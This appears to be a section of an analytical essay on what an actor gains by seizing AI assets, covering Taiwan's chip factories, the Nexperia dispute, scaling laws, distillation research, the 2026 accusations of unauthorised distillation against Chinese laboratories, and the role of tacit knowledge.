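*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies racing to build very powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took control of TSMC's factories. This set American and other Western companies back significantly,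 because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere. China gained computing power in some cases, if it managed to resume production.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that, in their games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and that action over Taiwan was important but generally not a "game changer". They add that delays to TSMC's planned American plants could make a real setback worse than the one assumed in the games. These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who ran the games. They are decent evidence that informed people think Taiwan's factories are worth fighting over, but they cannot show whether the factories would run after an invasion, because in a game the rules, the dice and the facilitator decide that.

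*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, AI work in Western countries would suffer far more than AI work in China. The West depends on Taiwan for its high-end AI chips, while China spends about as much on its own chip industry every year as the United States committed in its 2022 chip subsidy law, the CHIPS Act. The paper concludes that an invasion could turn the West's advantage in chips into a decisive Chinese advantage in AI. This argument does not depend on China getting any captured factory working.

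Extending the earlier formula for seized assets separates the two effects. Let V be the computing power that Taiwan's factories add each month, c the share of it that reached China before the invasion, and r the conversion rate afterwards. Before the invasion, China gets cV and everybody else gets (1 − c)V. Afterwards, China gets rV and, if it keeps all the output, everybody else gets nothing. China's own supply changes by (r − c)V, and the gap between the two sides moves in China's favour by (1 − 2c + r)V. Epoch AI's customs figures suggest c is about 0.1.

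| Conversion rate r | Change in China's supply | Change in everybody else's supply | Shift in China's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1V | −0.9V | 0.8V |
| 0.1 | None | −0.9V | 0.9V |
| 0.5 | +0.4V | −0.9V | 1.3V |

If the factories never reopen, China gets fewer chips than before but still improves its relative position by 0.8V a month. China would have to restore a tenth of the old output just to replace the Taiwanese-made chips it used to buy or smuggle. Most of the shift comes from denying chips to its rivals, which a blockade or missile strike would achieve about as well as an occupation.

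Hendrycks and colleagues have less support for the word "decisive". The United States would keep the chips it already had, about seven times China's stock by Epoch AI's count. If it received no new chips and China doubled its stock every year, China would need about 2.8 years to catch up, since 2^2.8 is roughly 7. American supply would not fall to zero, however, because Samsung and Intel make advanced chips outside Taiwan.

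China might also struggle to double anything. Its factories use many foreign machines, and the countries that make them would presumably stop servicing them after an invasion. But Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese suppliers will have 52 per cent of China's market for wafer-making equipment by 2028, up from an estimated 28 per cent in 2026. The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* becomes stronger as China makes more of its own equipment.

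### Legal control of half a supply chain

No army has captured an advanced chip factory, but in 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chip company whose supply chain ran through a rival state. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought it in 2019. Nexperia made wafers in Europe, and about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

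At the end of September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry froze Nexperia's assets to stop the company from moving operations to China (The Standard, *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*). The Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, then removed Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and gave control of the shares to an independent party (Yicai Global, *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*). The Dutch side now had the headquarters, the European factories and the voting rights, but the plant that finished most of the chips was still in Dongguan.

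Beijing responded by banning exports of the chips from Dongguan, and carmakers ran short of them. Nexperia stopped supplying wafers directly to its Chinese plants. It says it did so because the managers there refused wafers on normal commercial terms, withheld payments, ignored instructions and opened unauthorised bank accounts. Wingtech considers the Dutch managers' conduct an expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

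The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, and China relaxed its ban. The suspension did not return control to China, because the court's measures did not depend on the ministry's order. Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* confirms that the court upheld those measures in February 2026. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* wrongly describes the suspension as a return of control. By March carmakers had found other solutions to the shortage, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026).

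A year after the intervention, Nexperia was still split between its Dutch headquarters and its Chinese operations. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that the headquarters could not obtain financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech for $2 billion, while Wingtech was seeking $8 billion from the Dutch government. The interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thought the two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

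Measured by shipments, the Dutch side's conversion rate was at first no more than about 0.3, because the rest of the shipments came from Dongguan and a court order could not make a factory in another country ship anything. This measure is slightly unfair, because the government was trying to keep technology and production in Europe, which it may well have done, rather than to obtain more chips.

The Chinese half had the opposite problem, a working packaging plant without its usual wafers. It started looking for Chinese wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Its top executive claims it went from the cutoff to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). In November John Chang, the head of the Chinese business, said delivery times for certain components had fallen from 12–16 weeks to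 4–6, though ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026) notes that the business was still moving existing products to the new supply chain.

Both claims come from a company trying to reassure its customers, and one reached the public through state media. If they are roughly true, replacing a single missing input took most of a year, and doing so for the full range of products took longer. Nexperia China had its own staff, an undamaged plant and domestic suppliers who already made wafers for similar chips. An occupier in Taiwan would have to replace many inputs at once to make the world's most complicated chips, and some of those inputs would have no second supplier.

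### A taker with its own chip industry

China would still bring more expertise to a captured factory than most others could. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a large Chinese contract chipmaker, has experienced engineers and makes fairly advanced chips without EUV machines. It made the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor designed by Huawei and released in late 2025. Kwang and Lee say it was the most advanced chip produced in China at the time. They also cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared the chip's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

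SMIC's engineers could probably operate TSMC's older lines long before its newest ones, because the machines would be more familiar. In 2025 TSMC earned 74 per cent of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres and below, the more advanced generations. The older lines earned the remaining quarter or so, and they make useful chips for cars, power supplies and factories. The best AI processors come from the newest lines, where SMIC's experience would help least.

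A captured machine can be worth studying even if it does not run. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China, and China has been trying to build its own. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines and completed it in early 2025.

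According to TrendForce (2025), the team used components from older ASML systems. The prototype could generate EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic. One source told Reuters that the project would have been impossible without the engineers hired from ASML (heise online, *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*). The engineers evidently helped China get further than it would have with the parts alone.

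Chinese companies have since shown some of the pieces in public. At a trade fair in Shanghai in 2026, a start-up that grew out of research at Tsinghua University displayed an EUV light source and said volume production was three to five years away. Its low-power model produces a little over 15 watts, whereas ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha. All else equal, a 15-watt source takes about 17 times as long to expose each wafer, so a factory would need about 17 machines to match the output of one with a 250-watt source.

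China is further along with the older technology. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the rate at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026) says that no chipmaker has confirmed using the new machines in production. It adds that a chipmaker normally needs about a year to test a completely new lithography machine and at least another year to approve it for each layer of a chip.

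Analysts at the bank UBS, whom that article also cites, think China is about where ASML was in 2004 and will not have a practical EUV machine within ten years. That is much more pessimistic than the 2028 and 2030 dates for the Shenzhen prototype, but the forecasts are about different milestones. A laboratory could make a few working chips years before anyone had a machine reliable enough for continuous factory use. ASML took nearly two decades to get EUV into commercial use. A follower with the right engineers should be faster, since it already knows that the approach works and roughly how.

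Capturing TSMC's factories would give China complete EUV machines to take apart, along with TSMC's records of how it ran them. Switching the machines off remotely would stop production but would not prevent China from studying them. Destroying them would make both production and study much harder, which is presumably part of the appeal of the "broken nest" proposal. Even with complete machines to copy, Chinese industry would have to learn to make the parts. ASML's machine has hundreds of thousands of them, from more than 800 suppliers. Some of the hardest to make, such as the mirrors, depend on polishing and measuring methods that engineers could not work out from the finished part. A captured factory might therefore take years off China's EUV programme but add almost nothing to its supply of AI chips in the first year or two after an invasion.

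## From acquired data and model outputs to a capable model

Someone can copy data or a model's outputs without occupying a building, and the owner may not notice for months. But anyone who acquires data or outputs, unlike someone who steals weights, still has to train a model. How much training that takes depends on the kind of data.

### What each kind of data still needs

Raw text needs the most work to become a finished model. Pages collected from the web contain duplicates, spam and broken formatting, so engineers filter them and convert the rest into tokens before pre-training. Anyone who copied a laboratory's cleaned training set could skip the cleaning but would still need the chips for pre-training.

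Labelled data pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with a name or a legal question with a lawyer's reply. Developers use expert answers mostly in post-training. Anyone who obtains a copy of these answers avoids the labour of writing them, so they are worth more per page than raw text. They help only someone who already has a pre-trained model, though an open-weight model may be enough.

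User records are logs of what customers asked a model and what they did with its answers. Ratings and corrections show which answers people prefer. Most conversations teach a model nothing new, so engineers have to find the useful ones and remove private details. The logs also reflect one product and its customers, so they will be less useful to an acquirer with a different product.

A reinforcement-learning task is a problem with an automatic check, such as a faulty program with tests that pass once the fault is fixed. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever it did in the successful ones. Suppose a taker acquires 10,000 such tasks and its model makes 64 attempts at each, using 20,000 tokens per attempt. One pass through the tasks takes 12.8 billion tokens. Generating them with a model that has 49 billion active parameters would take about 3,500 chip-hours on H100-class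 chips at 10 per cent utilisation, not counting the compute needed to update the weights. A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish in three and a half hours, and a single eight-chip server would take 18 days.

The model also has to solve a task occasionally to learn from it. If it succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 47 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47). If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6 per cent, and nearly all the compute is wasted. A laboratory with a weak model may therefore gain nothing from tasks that are valuable to a laboratory with a stronger one.

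| Kind of data | Preparation | Training compute | What the taker must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Filtering, removing duplicates | A full pre-training run | A large cluster |
| Labelled or expert data | Checking, matching the model's format | Small | A good pre-trained model |
| User records | Removing private details, finding useful cases | Small | A pre-trained model and a similar product |
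| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Setting up the software and the checks | Many attempts at each task | A model that sometimes succeeds |
| Outputs of a stronger model | Discarding wrong or useless answers | Depends on the volume | A model able to learn from them |

### Why more data does little without more compute

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models of various sizes and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

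L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

The form of the equation has held up better than Hoffmann and colleagues' original values for it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula. The published values fit the data poorly and implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and two other methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper supported 20.

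There were two mistakes. The original software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues have since confirmed. The paper had also rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The corrected fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

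Another check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), found that the original paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2 per cent from what a standard formula gives, but the optimal ratio stays near 20 whichever count one uses. The fitting procedure is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), even though nobody derived its starting values from theory.

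Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with fixed compute, using more data means training a smaller model. The table applies the corrected fit to the compute used to train Chinchilla, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

| Training tokens | Parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 trillion | 700 billion | 2.028 |
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 7 billion | 2.031 |

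If a taker with this much compute had only 0.14 trillion tokens, acquiring ten times as much text would lower its loss from 2.028 to 1.974. Another tenfold increase, to 14 trillion tokens, would not help. To train on all of that text, the taker would have to shrink the model to 7 billion parameters, which would raise the loss to 2.031, so it would do better to leave nine-tenths of the text unused. If its compute also rose tenfold, it could train the 70-billion-parameter model on all 14 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.931.

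The best amount of training data grows roughly with the square root of compute, so an actor that acquires ten times as much data needs about a hundred times as much compute to make full use of it.

The example extrapolates beyond the original runs, which stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. It also leaves out repeated passes over a small dataset, which would make the first row look somewhat better. More importantly, the formula treats all text as equally good. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by researchers at DeepSeek, who found that better text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Replacing bad text with good text might therefore help a taker that has no spare chips, but adding more of the same text would not.

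A taker short of inference chips has another reason to want a lot of data, because extra data can reduce the compute needed to run a model even when it no longer makes the model better. The 7-billion-parameter model in the last row is a little worse than Chinchilla but takes a tenth of the compute to run. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of extra data overtraining, and developers do it deliberately when they expect to serve many users.

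### Chinese police video and commercial software

Facial recognition in China provides a rare measurement of what a firm gains from a large new supply of data. Chinese police forces collect more street video than any private company can, and they hire AI firms to process it. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province required the firm to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The firm can use what it learns in commercial products, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

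Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested this in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them to nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted each firm's new software in the official register where Chinese companies must record releases and major upgrades.

Because a police contract brings money, reputation and political connections as well as data, Beraja and colleagues compared two groups of firms that both had police contracts, rather than firms with and without them. In one group (387 firms), the first contract came from a "data-rich" prefecture, meaning one with more surveillance cameras per person than the median. In the other (532 firms), it came from a prefecture below the median. They measured how each firm's output changed after its first contract, then compared the change in the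 two groups. The other benefits of a contract should affect both groups alike, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the extra video.

After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, a 20.2 per cent increase on their pre-contract output. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, a 51.9 per cent increase. The two groups' output had followed the same trend before the contracts. The result held when Beraja and colleagues left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, counted only major releases, or looked only at firms whose first contract came from outside their home province.

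The gain was slow to appear. The difference in commercial products was about 1.0 after one year but 0.5 after eighteen months, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It did not clearly grow until the third year. These firms had the staff to use the data and the police department's permission to process it. An organization that stole an archive and had to work out what it contained would presumably need longer.

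The extra data also accounts for the smaller part of these firms' growth. By the study's estimates, firms with data-scarce contracts increased their commercial output by about 5.8 products over the same three years, so the additional video added about a third to an increase that was happening anyway.

Part of the effect could have come from experience in handling large datasets, since firms with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and transmitting data. Beraja and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how much of this software each firm had written before its contract. The estimates hardly changed, which suggests that the data itself was useful.

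The study has several weaknesses as a guide to seized data. It measures the number of cameras near the police department, not the video that a firm received. It counts products without measuring how good or profitable they were, and the program that sorted them by customer had a median accuracy of only 72 per cent. Facial recognition in the 2010s also depended heavily on a kind of data that the state controlled. A language model already trained on trillions of words might gain much less from another large archive. The study does show that lawful access to scarce data can noticeably raise an established firm's output, but its 20 per cent figure is not an estimate of what a thief would gain.

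### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer starts with a pre-trained student, writes questions that cover the desired skills, collects the teacher's answers, and throws out those that are wrong or useless. The student then trains on the remaining question-and-answer pairs, learning to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time.

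The student learns more from each answer if the developer can see the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1. A student that gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has confused the likelihood of sofas and roofs. If it trains on the single word "mat", the error is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, exactly what a perfect copy of the teacher would get, so the mistake is invisible. Distillation on probabilities uses

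error = −Σ p × ln q

where p is the teacher's probability for each word and q the student's. The confused student now scores 1.12 and the perfect copy 0.90, so training can correct the mistake. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can read these probabilities directly, but a customer of a public service usually gets only the text.

Distillation also moves part of the computing work to whoever runs the teacher. For each token, running a model takes about two operations per parameter and training one takes about six. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, it accounts for 20 of every 26 operations. A developer that buys the teacher's answers from a public service needs no chips for that part. It still needs chips to train the student on the answers, and somebody must already have pre-trained the student, which is a much larger job.

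### What a student gains from its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* in 2023, and later experiments have shown more precisely when imitation is worthwhile. Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way.

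Distillation produced better students than ordinary training when data or compute was modest. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up, though larger students needed more before it did. When the compute used to train the teacher was also counted, ordinary training was always the better way to produce a single model. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Someone who trains a student on a competitor's outputs benefits most, because the competitor has already trained the teacher.

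In these experiments, improving the teacher at first improved the student, then made no difference, and eventually made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference between teacher and student in the ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a weak student to reproduce. A taker with a small base model might therefore do better using last year's leading model as a teacher than this year's.

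These results come from fairly small models, English web text and full access to the teacher's probabilities. The exact thresholds probably do not apply to a large laboratory that trains a model on written answers about programming or mathematics. But the outcome surely still depends on the student's own size and compute, since the student has to store and reproduce whatever it learns.

Agents show the same dependence. A "skill" is a package of instructions, scripts and reference material that tells an agent how to do one type of job. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to a strong agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a weak one running on a small open-weight Qwen model. The strong agent completed 80.44 per cent of its tasks and the weak one 30.64 per cent, a conversion rate of 0.38. The strong agent checked its work and recovered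 from errors without written instructions to do so, while the weak one often failed to do these things.

Written procedures could make up much of the difference. Lyu and colleagues rewrote the skills to spell out steps that the weak agents had missed. Average pass rates rose to between 70.77 and 83.72 per cent across eight pairings of strong and weak agents, with no change to the weak models' weights. Much of the gain came from comparison with the strong agents' successful work. Rewriting the skills gave an average of 71.27 per cent with this comparison and 43.28 per cent without it.

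This is a much larger gain than the capacity gap would suggest, but it covers narrower abilities. Lyu and colleagues tested 20 types of task, using one example of each type to rewrite the skills and 29 others of that type to measure the result. A weak agent can apparently learn a routine for one type of document or spreadsheet from a single example. The experiment provides no evidence that it would then handle an unfamiliar job as well as the strong agent does.

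### The accusations of 2026

The largest alleged cases of distillation without permission involve Chinese companies and American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
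|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Besides answers to imitate, the laboratories wanted material for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that some of the exchanges produced training tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards. Grading may be the most efficient use of a stronger model, because the student model trains on its own attempts and needs only a short grade for each.

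Anthropic attributes the activity to the three companies "with high confidence", based on its own records of accounts and network activity. It says that in some cases other companies in the industry had seen the same actors. The post gives only totals and conclusions, so outsiders cannot use it to check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against China, so it benefits if people believe the accusation. This is a reason to be more cautious about its interpretation than about its counts, since a company should know how many requests its own servers received.

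OpenAI and Google made similar claims in the same month. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the US House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around access restrictions to collect outputs from OpenAI's models. It also reports that Google had documented attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models.

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named, and puts the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

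The advisory also claims that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It describes distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy and says the practice shortens their development time and cuts their costs.

Two details suggest that the advisory's lists of models are not exact, though neither refutes its main accusation. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have had later versions in mind. They also list the smaller gpt-oss among the models that Moonshot AI distilled, although it is an open-weight model.

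China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson also said American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively, but did not name any of the reports.

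In its statement, the ministry both denies the accusation and defends the practice, but does not address any of the models or exchanges in the advisory. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The public record therefore consists of the accusers' detailed claims, based mostly on evidence only they hold, and a general denial.

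### How much distillation explains

Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges does not show how much the student models improved. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. By that reasoning, MiniMax would depend on Claude nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek does, which is hard to believe. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, or got more from each exchange.

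The volume of exchanges is too small to have supplied most of a large model's pre-training data. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 16.5 million exchanges in Anthropic's three totals would come to about 33 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training but only about 2 per cent of the text used to train Chinchilla, which is a small model by current standards. The total could be higher, because agents' exchanges can run much longer than 2,000 tokens and the companies allegedly used other American models too. But pre-training on this scale needs trillions of tokens, and the agencies refer to billions. Moonshot AI must have built the trillion-parameter base of Kimi K2 mostly from other data and with its own compute.

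The costs support a similar conclusion. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But 150,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $3,000 at $10 per million tokens, and even a hundred times as much data would add only $300,000. The published figure could well be misleading if R1 relied on a teacher model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but OpenAI or Anthropic would have paid that cost, not DeepSeek.

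Measuring the benefit of a teacher's outputs requires training the same base model twice with the same compute, once with the outputs and once without. Suppose a base model scores 50 on a test, the laboratory's own post-training raises it to 70, and adding the teacher's outputs raises it to 78. The outputs added 8 points. Without the score of 70 for comparison, an observer might credit distillation with the full 28-point gain over the base model, or might conclude that the student is a copy if they saw only its 78 and the teacher's 80.

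Lyu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their agents when they isolated the 28-point gain from the strong agents' work. Anthropic does not measure any gain in the models it alleges were built by copying Claude, and could hardly do so without access to their training. Just Security, which argues for sanctions on the companies, concedes that the improvement is "difficult to measure from the outside".

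Comparisons of American and Chinese models over time don't settle the question either. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A laboratory would fall behind by some months whether it imitated each American release or did its own research with a fraction of the chips.

Anthropic claims, more narrowly than the agencies, that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Its narrower claim is more plausible than calling distillation the core of their work, and it fits the experiments, in which a teacher model helps most when the student model is large and its compute is limited. These laboratories have strong base models, skilled engineers and too few chips, so they should benefit more than most. A group with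 only a few rented servers could buy the same outputs and get a good coding assistant for a narrow set of tasks.

A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it. Some of the student models that Busbridge and colleagues trained did better than their teachers. Those were small models, but a larger student can also go on to reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for writing programs that pass tests, whether or not the teacher could have written those programs. Some American officials, however, expect imitation to keep China permanently behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", AP reports.

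## The people and know-how that seized assets depend on

Distillation can give a laboratory some of a stronger model's abilities, but not the engineers who built that model. A taker that wants to train its own next model, or keep a captured data centre or chip factory running, needs people who know how. If the original staff had written down everything they knew, the taker could steal the documents too, but sociologists of science have spent about fifty years studying how much experts leave out of what they write.

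### Laser builders and bomb designers

The classic case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Nobody else had then got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. It cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that were building the laser and five North American ones that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, even with unpublished internal reports, though several had tried. The successful groups had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

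In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives one reason for the failures. Builders who had seen a working laser knew to mount the heavy capacitor in a metal frame close to the top electrode. Those with only a circuit diagram, which shows how parts are connected but not how far apart they should be, naturally put it on the bench. The connecting wire was then too long for the electrical pulse to build up fast enough, so the device looked like a laser but produced no beam.

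The experts could be wrong about which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

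Some of the failures happened simply because competing laboratories kept details from one another. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. A thief with a laboratory's private files would get past this secrecy, but still wouldn't learn what the builders hadn't noticed themselves.

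Collins did not rule out that a laboratory could build the laser from documents alone, though even one such case would have refuted the strong version of his claim. He admitted that a new experimental technique was probably an unusually good illustration of his argument. He also noted that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so skilled groups can sometimes find the missing knowledge through their own research. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much longer delay, in which Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Collins attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

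In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if the existing designers of nuclear weapons died without training successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

Their evidence came partly from interviews with American designers, which MacKenzie describes at length in *Knowing Machines*. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed judgement to know which predictions to trust. A recruit with a background in physics took about five years to become useful. By the designers' counts, the United States had only fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

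The planners of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory underestimated how much of the work was practical. They first planned for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

The interviews should be discounted somewhat, because the designers were using the same argument to oppose a ban on nuclear tests. The historical record is mixed. Soviet scientists took four years to copy an American bomb from a spy's detailed description, slightly longer than the original project had taken, but they also had to build an industry to supply the material. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data, yet its first three tests failed or disappointed. Livermore had deliberately tried a new design instead of copying one, so those results are not good evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge.

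If each country had to discover the essential skills by trial and error, other countries' first nuclear tests should often have failed. MacKenzie reports that they all seem to have succeeded, and accepts that this counts against the strong version of the argument. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They produced a design but did not have to build it, a step for which Los Alamos had needed many of its extra staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, concede that people prepared to take short cuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly.

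A lack of know-how therefore seems more likely to delay whoever seizes the assets than to stop them permanently, and the delay is longest for those who want the best possible performance.

### Which AI skills are hard to write down

Copies of a weight file are identical, unlike lasers, but the engineer who first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM still needed help, much as Collins's laser builders did. He had the files but needed Moonshot AI's staff to correct some of them. After that, anyone could download the corrected files, whereas each new laser laboratory had to arrange its own visit.

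AI researchers can also replace judgement with experiments more easily than weapons designers could. Nuclear tests were expensive, and no instrument could survive inside the bomb. A researcher can try an idea on a small model in hours and inspect every number in it. The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests. A developer can afford only a few, results from small models do not always carry over, and staff have to judge whether an odd reading weeks into a run is harmless. Tacit knowledge should therefore matter little for running a stolen model and much more for training the next one. It should matter most in chip factories, since China's prototype lithography machine reportedly depended heavily on engineers hired from ASML.

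MacKenzie's argument depends on a contrast between explicit knowledge, which people can copy, and tacit knowledge, which they have to pass on in person or recreate. Model weights don't fit this contrast. Nobody can write down how a model produces a good computer program, so its skill is tacit in the ordinary sense, but a thief can copy it exactly in the time it takes to copy a file. If the model is good at AI engineering, the thief gets some of the expertise they lack along with the weights.

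### Algorithmic secrets and larger clusters

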